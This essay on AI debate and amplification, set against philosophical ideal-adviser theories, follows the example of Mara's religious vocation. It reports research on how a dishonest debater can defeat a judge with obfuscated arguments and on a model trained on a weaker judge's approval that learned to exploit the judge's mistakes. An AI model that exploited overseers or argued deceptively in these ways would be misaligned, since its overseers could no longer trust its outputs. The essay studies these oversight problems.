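The formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win, which means she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge's rule H gives the verdict "yes". Any problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of this kind with a rule H that runs in polynomial time, so optimal play solves the problem.

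The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies her rule without error. Irving and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and describe the complexity results as analogies. It matters more for the comparison with ideal advisers that the theorem lets the mathematician choose a judge to suit each problem. It does not show that a particular person, with her own way of judging, can decide every problem in the class. The right rule is obvious for the prime count, but for Mara's question somebody would first have to know which closing statements settle whether a life would be good for her.

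Given a suitable rule, the judge may need to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits, or single yes-or-no values, that a judge must inspect. For a problem that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, log s + 3 bits are enough. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 33 bits for a circuit of a billion gates, or roughly four letters of text.

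### Where the information is

No copy in a consultation tree knows very much, but the two AI systems in a debate may know nearly everything relevant. Only the judge is bounded. She has what the debaters choose to show her and whatever she already knows or can check.

This can be an advantage. A debater who had read all of the religious community's records could point out that the community takes new members' savings and is short of money, a connection that the copies of Mara could miss. A debater arguing against joining would have a motive to point this out.

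Suppose Alice advises Mara to join and mentions, among other things, that members stay close to their families. Bob replies that recent members see their families once a year. Alice answers that the restriction lasts only two years. Bob quotes the community's rule, which mentions no such limit, and Mara decides for Bob without looking at the accounts, the daily routine or her prospects at work. She assumes that if Alice had said something false and more important about any of these, Bob would have attacked that instead. She also accepts that family visits matter enough to decide the question, because neither debater disputed it.

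So Mara accepts as true any claim that Bob doesn't challenge. If both systems make the same mistake, or Bob notices a mistake but can't explain it in terms she understands, she won't find out. Her ignorance is harmless only if Bob is capable, well informed and trying hard to win.

Irving and colleagues worried about judgments that combine several kinds of evidence, since a debate follows only one. They suggest that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, and are unsure about other cases. Counts of primes can be added, but Mara's considerations may not combine so simply, because seeing her family only once a year could be a small loss if she comes to love the life of prayer and a severe one if she doesn't.

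They also had doubts about the judges, because people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. A judge might also be unable to keep a long debate in mind, and see only a few statements at a time. In theory that is no obstacle, but they suspected real people would make more mistakes this way.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could tell which block was wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) discusses debates in which the honest debater can't locate the error, a problem Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know some step is wrong, but neither can tell which.

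*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from number theory. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smallest factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows she is wrong, but he can't tell which range she is wrong about without finding the factor. He has to guess, and he will probably pick a range about which everything Alice says is true.

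Similar arguments are possible outside number theory. To defend a false claim F, Alice can choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". A conditional counts as false here only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of her assertions is false. If A is true, the conditional is false, and if A is false, the first assertion is. Alice can then defend each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds, her argument has 1,024 steps, of which one is false.

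In Mara's case, F might be the claim that the community will still be solvent in ten years, and A the claim that its membership will grow. Both debaters might have strong general reasons to doubt F, such as the history of similar communities, without knowing which of the 1,024 steps is wrong.

If an argument has 1,024 steps and one is flawed, a judge who checks a step at random will find it sound 1,023 times out of 1,024. She learns almost nothing from this, because every step of an honest argument would also be sound. She would need to check 512 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw. She also cannot reject arguments just for being long, since honest ones may be long too. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation arose naturally in earlier experiments. Consultation trees have a version of the same problem, because a copy may divide an easy question into parts that no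 copy can answer.

### Two repairs and what they assume about the judge

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed in 2023, requires Alice to write out her whole argument before Bob replies, in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and points to a mistake, and the judge examines only that step. Alice can no longer rely on an argument too long for anyone to write down. An honest debater with realistic computing power can win even if the dishonest one has unlimited power. But the guarantee covers a much narrower range of conclusions than the original theorem did, because each conclusion must have a complete argument of manageable length that a person could verify given enough time.

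The proof models human judgment as an oracle that the debaters and the judge can consult. In its more realistic version, the oracle's answers can vary at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study and estimates a three-in-four chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

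Random disagreement among raters is therefore not a problem. But the debate establishes what raters would say about the study, so if most of them make the same mistake about studies of that kind, the conclusion will be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to a judge who gives incorrect answers to some set of questions. They assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately.

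The number of ratings depends on K, which measures how much a small change in the raters' probabilities can change the probability of the conclusion. The number does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can be very large. When K is 1, meaning the change is not magnified, the formula in the 2023 paper gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, has an easier job than before because he gives each subclaim a probability and does not have to say which is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says its probability is too high or too low, and they divide that subclaim further. A human judges the last remaining claim. Alice is rewarded for Bob's errors only if she correctly says whether his probability was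 too high or too low, and larger errors earn her more.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw again at the next step, his estimate will be off by about a hundredth, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself.

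But Bob can also cast slight doubt on every step of a correct argument, so an honest Alice needs one that can withstand small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10, since each could have a 10% chance of being false even if it were certain that one of them was. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, an argument from their individual results to the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4. So an argument from the testimony of many former members would suit Mara's debate better than a chain of ten conditions.

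Some correct arguments have no stable version, and the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Their main theorem originally contained a mistake, and a July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability. Bob's work increases steeply with the number of subclaims, q, because the amount of computation he must do includes a factor of 2^(3q). For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the method is better suited to arguments that divide into two or three parts at a time.

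The proof, however, treats human judgment in the last round as the ground truth, without even the random variation that doubly-efficient debate allows. Both repairs deal with debaters who can't find a flaw, not with a judge who is consistently wrong about the claim she must decide. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

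### Experiments with a hidden text

Irving and colleagues suggested imitating debaters who are more capable than the judge by giving the debaters information she lacks. In most later experiments of this kind, the debaters could read a text and the judge could not. Researchers can then measure how often judges are right with no help, after a debate, and after reading the text themselves. The difference between the last two rates indicates how closely a bounded judge approaches an informed one.

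In the first attempt, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one written argument for each of two answers, and the arguments did not help (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). They then added a round of counterarguments, but judges still did about equally well with or without the arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

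Longer exchanges between skilled people worked better. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited mostly experienced competitive debaters to argue about science-fiction stories. The judges could question the debaters, but saw only quotations from each story, which on average covered at most 1.8% of it per round. They began close to 50% and were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 46% of the judges' mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, debate was no better than a single adviser.

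*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports good results with AI debaters on similar stories and allows all three comparisons.

| Judges | No help | After debate | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% | 89% or more |
| AI models | 48% | 76% | 92.5% |

For the AI judges, debate closed about 62% of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and having all of it. For people it seems to have closed nearly the whole gap, but that estimate assumes informed judges would score 89%, a figure from an earlier study of different readers and a wider set of questions. Khan and colleagues expected 89% to be too low, because they used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. If informed judges would have scored 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap.

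The same study has some evidence for the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Judges became more accurate as the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness, but less accurate when they selected single advisers the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind review, reports a smaller gain of about 4% in judge accuracy from training debaters against each other on stories of this kind.

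Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with no help. But all the judges, including the weakest, did best when they could read the article themselves. On tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. Part of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore come from the quotations, because the debaters found the relevant passages for the judge. That help is useful, but it doesn't show that the judge got better at weighing a difficult argument.

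### Results from 2026

In the newest human experiment, which hid no text from the judges, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments on scientific and technological subjects that few of the judges knew much about. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Combining several judges by a weighted vote gave a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

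These are real improvements, but judges chose between two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment had no group of fully informed judges, so we can't tell how much of the gap between them and these judges remained. Some judges answered a related question that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily have been chance, so it is unclear whether hearing one line of argument improved their grasp of the wider subject. AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may also be chance.

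Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. A stronger AI model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, and a critic told a weaker AI judge whether it agreed with them. This improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking with a critic than without one.

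Training is closer to what the inventors of debate intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it for a weaker AI judge's approval, with and without a critic. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level much longer. A model trained with an answer checker, in effect a perfectly informed judge, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

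That success depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short critique may leave out an explanation that the judge needs.

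None of these experiments tests the long, narrowing debate that the theory relies on. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, three rounds were no better than one. In the 2026 training experiments, however, an extra round did make up for a weaker judge. There is fair evidence that a capable critic can help a less capable judge, but very little about whether nine steps of argument and reply can substitute for a billion statements.

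### Questions without an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers had to know the right answer to score the judges. The answer was always a fact about a story, a technology or a piece of mathematics, so the experiments do not test judgments of value. In 2018, Irving and colleagues asked for experiments on moral questions about which the judge is biased. They recognized that someone could easily trust debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

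*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) is the closest to an exception. It used subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters had an answer key, and recorded the AI models' beliefs before they debated. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. Without an answer key, such an experiment can measure which debater persuades the judge but not whether the judge decided correctly.

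Mara's choice involves both kinds of question. Researchers could test how well a debate informs her about the community's debts or its rule on family visits, because other people can read the accounts and the rule. To run the same test on her verdict about joining, they would need to compare it with the verdict of a judge who fully understood what both lives are like. That judge would be the ideal adviser, and the critics deny that such an adviser could exist, or that Mara would have reason to listen to it.

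## The objection that the adviser is a different agent

A fully informed Mara would have lived, at least in imagination, through decades of prayer in the community and decades at her present job. She would know far more than Mara and would probably care about different things. Mara could accept that this person would want her to join and still wonder why that should matter to her. Rosati bases her first argument against ideal adviser theories on this doubt.

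### Rosati's argument

The argument begins with an idea that many defenders of ideal advisers share. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based theories is that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, quotes Railton's similar remark that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him at all, even if he were rational and aware. Philosophers call this kind of view internalism because it holds that nothing can be good for a person unless it is linked to her own psychology.

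The link can't require that people always want what is good for them, since they may be drunk or misinformed. Rosati therefore looks at people under what she calls "ordinary optimal conditions". Norlin (1995) explains that a person is in these conditions when she is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Hawkins adds that the conditions rule out being asleep, delusional or clinically depressed. Most people are in them most of the time. These conditions require no special knowledge, so they are much less demanding than full information.

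In a passage that Shemmer quotes, Rosati requires only that a person in these conditions "would care about the fact that something would prompt her concern" under ideal conditions. The person doesn't also have to be attracted to the good thing itself. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler, may still crave milk, but he should care somewhat if he learns that Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids. Rosati developed this view in a 1996 article, and Hawkins calls it two-tier internalism. It requires that the person's ideal self want the thing for her and that her ordinary self care what her ideal self would want.

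The argument against ideal advisers then has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what she can care about. If an adviser's wishes are to determine her good, she must be able to care about those wishes under ordinary optimal conditions.
2. An adviser with full information needs capacities and experiences that the person lacks.
3. Gaining these would change what she cares about.
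4. A person may not care what someone with such different concerns would want for her.
5. So an ideal adviser may favor something that the person has no reason to pursue, and the theory would be wrong to call it good for her.

Norlin illustrates the middle premises with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathize with the friends to appreciate how much this hurts them. But if she has no empathy herself, her adviser's wish that she would stop may not move her. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate, and who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to.

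Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's desire to solve another hard problem has little to do with what would make the laborer's life good. The advice model was meant to deal with such cases, because an adviser can see that theorems would bore the laborer and recommend something else. But Shemmer points out that this relies on the adviser's good will. John may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but that wish serves John's goals. An adviser whose goals had moved far enough from Mara's might likewise want things for her that serve the adviser's own goals.

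Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would solve this but make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards Mara means wanting what is good for her, and her good is what the theory was supposed to define. Murphy compares Rosati's objection with a familiar complaint about Rawls's theory of justice, that decisions made by imaginary contractors do not bind real people.

### How much an adviser may change

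Rosati (1995) does not think that every change in the adviser disqualifies her advice. Mara might reject the advice because the fully informed person is "not really her", but Rosati grants that the two need not be the same person in the ordinary sense. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* describes the fully informed standpoint as a "birds-eye point of view" that would take in all the points of view a person would have in her different possible lives. A person can give verdicts from this standpoint authority over her if they address the concerns that led her to seek them. If Mara were afraid of wasting her life or deserting her family, an adviser who addressed those fears would have some claim on her attention, even if Mara did not recognize herself in the adviser at all.

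This concession makes the objection harder to dismiss, because it no longer depends on puzzles about personal identity. It depends on whether Mara's concerns would survive her becoming fully informed. According to Shemmer, Rosati argued that becoming fully informed would change someone's personality so much that we can't be sure it wouldn't introduce repugnant traits. Someone who had vividly imagined every cruelty and disappointment open to her might well become callous.

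Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied to Rosati on two points. One was Rosati's complaint that full information theories identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu answered that these ideals are also among the person's motivations. This seems right, and it weakens the fourth premise in some cases. If the tactless friend wishes she were more sensitive, she already has reason to listen to an empathetic adviser.

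Beaulieu also argued that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial, but this is a less convincing defense of the theory. If "beneficial" means good for the person, it presupposes the notion that the adviser was supposed to define, as benevolence did. If it means only that the adviser judges more accurately, someone still has to show that knowing more facts improves what a person cares about. The reply works better if the adviser's verdict is only evidence of what is good for Mara. There would then be a separate standard of what is good for her, and the changes might bring her adviser closer to it.

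Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted. Many probably would. For example, someone choosing a career would be very interested in a letter from herself thirty years in the future, even though people can change a great deal in that time.

Hawkins challenges the first premise by distinguishing goods that a person already has from goods that she could have. It is very hard to believe that writing is now intrinsically good for Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure or happiness from it and sees no value in it. Possible goods are different, because a person may have to change greatly to have some of them. Martha is an artist with recurring depression, and she suspects, correctly, that the depression improves her art. A medication would end the depression, but she would lose much of her creativity. She could then have healthy relationships,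 which are impossible for her now, and succeed at other things. Even if this would be her best possible life, a full description of it might not move her at all, because she may not identify with the person who would live it. Hawkins concludes that taking the medication could still be her best choice.

Mara's case is similar. Joining the community would probably be what Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, calls radical change, a change in several of a person's core values or in some deeper feature of her psychology. If Hawkins is right about Martha, joining could be best for Mara even though nothing about it appeals to her present self. This does not support ideal advisers, since Hawkins doubts that a fully informed self would reliably recognize what is good for the actual one. But it complicates the test of bounded overseers, because staying close to Mara's present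 concerns helps an overseer do well by Rosati's standard but may also lead it to overlook goods that she can't yet care about.

### Galaxy Joe and the ghost

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks a fully informed version of an ordinary person would be more like a god, though philosophers often write as if a few modest improvements could make someone fully informed. He imagines a version of himself whose brain is a galaxy-sized computer, as efficient as physics allows, and calls this version "galaxy Joe".

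Galaxy Joe shows the actual Joe his ideal world. In it, complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe calls it a bit like happiness, and tries an analogy with abstract jazz. Joe asks whether it is conscious, and Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see for himself. Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a terrible mistake.

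Carlsmith does not think it matters much whether galaxy Joe is the same person as Joe, since some looser psychological continuity might be enough. He is troubled that Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or gone wrong. Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but this proves little, because brainwashing also produces agreement. A dog could also be turned into a galaxy-sized mind. Few owners would think that this mind had much authority over whether to put down the actual dog, and Carlsmith finds it hard to say what makes people different.

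Carlsmith also describes a more modest adviser, which he calls a ghost. The ghost starts with Joe's present values and can look at the world from outside his life, including how things would have gone if he had grown up differently. Joe might consult one ghost or a whole civilization of them, but he would take responsibility for the decision himself. A ghost is much closer to Joe than galaxy Joe is, but Carlsmith still expects it to change. It begins by caring about status as much as Joe does, but it stands outside society and can't have ordinary status. It also sees very clearly that Joe is one creature among many, and Carlsmith imagines it gradually paying more attention to everyone else. A person's concerns could therefore shift just because she had stepped out of her own life, without any increase in intelligence.

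### Every copy is Mara

Rosati and Carlsmith were writing about advisers who know an enormous amount, and applying the objection to a consultation tree is a further step. The second premise fails for every copy in the tree, so the third does not apply. A copy of Mara has Mara's brain, memories and concerns, and between fifteen minutes and a few days to think, depending on the version. She needs no capacity that Mara lacks, and she has not imagined a life of prayer so fully that it has converted her. As long as she is calm and rested, she is in Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions.

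One of Carlsmith's readers said he would trust an alter ego who saw more and thought better than he did, even above himself, as long as its mind was within the range that evolution has produced. He expected judgment to break down outside that range, because human judgment relies on cues that work only in familiar surroundings. This concern applies to Galaxy Joe, who is far outside the range, but not to the copies, which are inside it by definition.

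A critic could redirect the objection from the copies to the tree as a whole. The tree draws on far more information than Mara could hold, and it might design a rocket that none of its copies could explain. But the third premise is about a change in what someone cares about, and a tree has no concerns to compare with Mara's. The root writes the tree's answer, so if the root advises joining, the advice comes from someone who shares Mara's concerns and has read ten reports. Mara can care about this verdict roughly as she would about her own opinion after a day with a good set of files. She also has less reason to worry about the root's good will, because they start out with the same goals.

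So each copy avoids Rosati's objection, but the answer may not, because it depends on how the copies divide up the question and on how being a copy affects a person.

### Drift over many steps

Mara's question changes as it moves down the tree. The root might want to know whether life in the community would be good for her, and ask whether she would be glad in ten years that she had joined. The copy who gets this question can't observe Mara's future, so she asks whether long-standing members are glad they joined. The next copy asks what members say when interviewed, and the one after that asks how many describe themselves as content. Each replacement seems reasonable to the copy who makes it, but Mara would not accept the last question in place of the first, because people can be content with lives that she would now regard as a waste.

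A simple model shows how quickly such losses can add up. Suppose a step keeps Mara's endorsement if she would accept its output as a fair substitute for its input. Suppose also that each step does so with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that nothing corrects a step that fails. The probability that all n steps succeed is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 for 10 steps and 0.37 for 100. In a ten-level tree, sending a question from top to bottom and its answer all the way back takes 18 steps between copies, so the probability that they all succeed is 0.83.

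These numbers are invented, and the model is too pessimistic in one respect. Each copy in a basic tree starts afresh, so a copy who has a change of heart can pass it on only through a short written answer. The model also assumes that copies err independently, but copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes. This correlation makes a whole chain more likely to go well, but when a chain goes badly, the other copies are less likely to notice.

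Christiano's response to drift is to keep the steps small. In a comment to Carlsmith, he agreed that "good" can't simply mean what an idealized version of himself would judge good, though he found the idea useful as a guide. An arbitrary idealization might approve of itself, as a brainwashed person does. He hoped to get around this with small steps, "each of which ratifies the next". The approval then comes from the person before each change instead of the person after it. Mara today can decide whether to trust herself after a week of rest and reading. If she does, the rested Mara can decide about the next step.

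This is an improvement on being told to trust galaxy Joe. Another reader compared it to passing a hard problem to a version of himself with a bit more time, who may pass it on again. People already do this when they sleep on a decision. But approving of each step does not mean approving of the whole sequence, as in the chain of questions about contentment, where every copy was happy with the question she passed on.

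Christiano also thought the simple version would lose its value after a few small steps, once people had fixed the most obviously broken and urgent things about their situation. They would then face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. He added that even the first steps involve value judgments, because a person has conflicting desires and different steps could shift the balance between them. For example, a week of quiet reading before Mara's decision might favor the community, because quiet and reading are what the community offers, even though it sounds like a neutral way to prepare.

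Error correction can help. A copy who saw the root's question next to the one about how many members are content would object at once. If such checks caught nine failures in ten, the failure rate would drop from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure would rise from 0.37 to 0.90. But the checker has to see both ends of a chain, so she needs more context than the basic tree gives anyone. She is also another copy of Mara, so if half of the failures are of a kind that Mara would never notice, checking by her copies cannot raise the chance above 0.61.

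One of Carlsmith's readers proposed a stricter check for dangerous lines of thought. Some copies would explore such a line of thought in a locked room, and a supervising copy would read their conclusion only if they all passed a lie-detector test while denying that they had found anything that would corrupt a reader. The test would catch explorers who knew that something had gone wrong, but not those who had been converted and sincerely regarded the change as an insight.

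### A few minutes and a narrow task

William Saunders and Wei Dai, who have both written about Christiano's program, discuss "low-bandwidth" overseers, who see only a very small amount of information at a time. The restriction is useful because a short message leaves little room for the kind of persuasive bad answer that could spread from copy to copy. But Wei Dai worries that it also keeps the overseer from using much of what she knows. A person can use a good deal of her knowledge, including her sense of what matters, only when she sees the whole situation. When she sees only a fragment, she can do little more than follow instructions.

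Suppose Mara's father is ill. One copy of Mara has fifteen minutes to find out how often adults visit parents who live three hours away. She looks it up and answers "a few times a year". A copy further up then concludes that the community's rule of one visit a year is strict but not outlandish. The first copy loves her father as much as Mara does, but she couldn't have known that her answer would affect how often Mara could see him. Her love therefore made no difference to the answer, which any competent stranger would also have given.

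If we apply Rosati's concession to Mara, an ideal adviser might address the concerns that made her ask even if the adviser isn't Mara in the ordinary sense. The copy with fifteen minutes is as close to Mara as anyone could be, but her answer doesn't address those concerns at all.

That would do no harm if narrow copies handled only facts and copies who knew the original question made all the judgments. But probably no one could divide the work so neatly. A narrow copy who decides what to leave out of a short answer is judging what matters without knowing what the answer is for.

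The obvious remedy is to let the copies live longer and see more. With a month instead of a day, a copy could learn where her question came from, notice if it was the wrong one, and spend longer on her reply. In the ten-level tree, giving each copy a month would raise the total work from 3 million person-years to about 91 million. Longer messages would also leave more room to argue persuasively for a bad answer.

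The most serious drawback comes from Rosati's own premises. A copy who spent months on the memoirs of religious people might acquire new sensibilities and come to care about different things. She would then be a small-scale version of the ideal adviser, and Mara could ask why this person's wishes should matter to her. The best lifespan is presumably long enough for a copy to apply her concerns to the question and short enough for her to keep them. A few days or weeks seems plausible, since people often think hard about something for that long without changing what they care about. But the right length probably depends on the subject, and for religious vocation it may be rather short.

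### Knowing that one is a copy

A copy of Mara who knows she is a copy has also lost almost everything that Mara has. No one is expecting her for dinner, she has no career to protect, and she will have no future once she has sent her answer. Mara values her independence and professional reputation, but the copy has no profession and depends entirely on the people who run the tree.

If Carlsmith's ghost would become less attached to his life by stepping outside it, the same could happen to a copy of Mara. This might bias her answer to Mara's question, because the community asks its members to give up their careers and their standing in the world, and the copy has already lost hers. She might underestimate how much Mara would miss them, or overestimate it because she resents her own loss. Either way, her own situation would be influencing her judgment of Mara's.

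The copy's short life gives some protection here. After one day, most people would still care intensely about their families, and a copy might take her task more seriously because the real Mara will have to live with the result. Giving copies longer lives so that they have more context would weaken this protection. Another option is to keep them from finding out that they are copies, but they would then reason from false beliefs about their situation and might misunderstand why they kept getting such odd questions.

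Christiano's definition offers a better answer, because it doesn't require anyone to wake up inside a computer. The person who consults the machine could sit at an ordinary desk and go home to her family in the evening. The systems that might replace the tree are trained to predict the replies of a person like that. The worry about lost ties is therefore serious for a literal simulation of Mara and much less so for the practical versions. However, the practical versions need real replies to learn from, and if those replies must be Mara's, the time she can spend giving them is limited.

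### The judge who stays herself

Debate needs no copies because the judge is Mara herself. Unlike a copy, she keeps her job and her family and knows why she asked the question. The debaters might be as alien as galaxy Joe, but it doesn't matter what they want for her, because she makes the decision. The second premise fails for the judge, so debate starts out with a stronger answer to Rosati than the tree has.

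The difficulty is that the judge gives the verdict just after listening to a debate. People often change their minds in response to arguments, and nobody thinks this makes them different agents. Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions include being aware of the available information, so they allow for a good deal of learning. But the debaters chose a few statements from an enormous number because they expected them to persuade Mara, and some may do so by changing what she cares about.

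Carlsmith has an example that fits this worry. A certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors in logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She may regard the book as a kind of brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would think it had shown her a more compelling way of life. If her values depend on her own idealized attitudes, no independent truth about value settles which view is right.

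In Mara's debate, Alice might give a true description of a morning in the chapel, so well written that Mara's ambitions begin to seem small to her. Bob can reply that many mornings are dull, or describe the satisfactions of her work just as beautifully, but he can't expose a lie, because Alice hasn't told one. The central claim of Irving and colleagues, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, therefore doesn't protect Mara here, and she might choose the life with the better description.

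Carlsmith considers a test for cases like this. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content, that counts against it. To apply the test to debate, researchers could have the debaters swap sides and repeat the debate before a similar judge. If Alice won both times, the verdict would reflect her skill more than the merits of joining. But Carlsmith sees two problems with the test. It would count against people's attachments to whatever family or hometown they happen to have, even though those attachments seem legitimate. And some corrupting messages might pass because they work only with their particular content.

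Mara could also set limits in advance, modeled on Christiano's small steps. For example, she might agree to hear evidence about money, family visits and the experience of former members, but nothing meant to make her feel the attraction of either life. That would keep her concerns fairly stable during the debate, but it would also deprive her of the vivid understanding that Railton and Rawls thought a good choice requires. The limits would also favor her present outlook, which is part of what she is trying to decide about.

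Mara can protect herself more simply by waiting, which a short-lived copy cannot do. If Alice's description of the chapel still moves her after a month of ordinary life, it probably appeals to something she cares about. If the effect has worn off, she can ignore the verdict. Waiting helps less against a lasting change, because she would then judge the debate by the concerns it gave her.

None of this matters for much of what Mara needs to know. Whether the community is in debt has the same answer whoever asks, and she has reason to care about that answer whether it comes from a copy, a debater or an accountant. Rosati's objection is about the verdict on joining. If the root advises Mara to stay in her job, the advice fits her present concerns, provided that the question hasn't changed as it passed through the tree. But every copy started with those concerns, and none has had time to come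 to love the life of prayer. Similarly, a tree of Marthas might advise against the medication, even if Hawkins is right that it would be the best choice. If Mara judges a debate and decides to join, she may have seen something that her copies could not, or Alice may have changed her. She will be the same person in the ordinary sense either way, so she can't use that to tell which happened.

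## The objection that no single standpoint can compare different lives

When Rosati raises the worry about an alien adviser, she assumes that a fully informed Mara could exist and asks why the actual Mara should listen to her. Rosati and Sobel also object that no such person could exist. She would have to appreciate the life of prayer as a contented member of the community does, appreciate the career as an ambitious professional does, and then prefer one of them, and it isn't clear whose preference that would be.

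### Lives that have to be lived

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that identifying a person's well-being with what she would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. He doubted the prospect of "uniting the experience of all lives we could lead into a single consciousness". A reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* considers this the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years, although Sobel later reprinted the article in a book that defends subjectivism.

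The argument depends on two claims, which crazy88 and a co-author summarize in their LessWrong post. The first is that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and the second is that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Mara can read the community's timetable, but she may not learn from it what the same psalms come to mean after ten years. If she spent those ten years there, she might come to find office life unbearable.

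If an adviser can judge a life only by living it, and living it changes her, it is hard to see how she could become fully informed. The difficulty depends on both claims. She could live every life if doing so did not change her, and she would not need to live any of them if she could judge them from descriptions.

### Reports, lives in series and amnesia

The simplest way to inform the adviser is to give her reports, but Sobel's first claim implies that for some lives reports would not be enough, however long and accurate they were. She would also have to interpret them with the sensibilities she already has, so three hours of silence before breakfast might sound like a punishment to her even if it seemed like freedom to the person who wrote the report.

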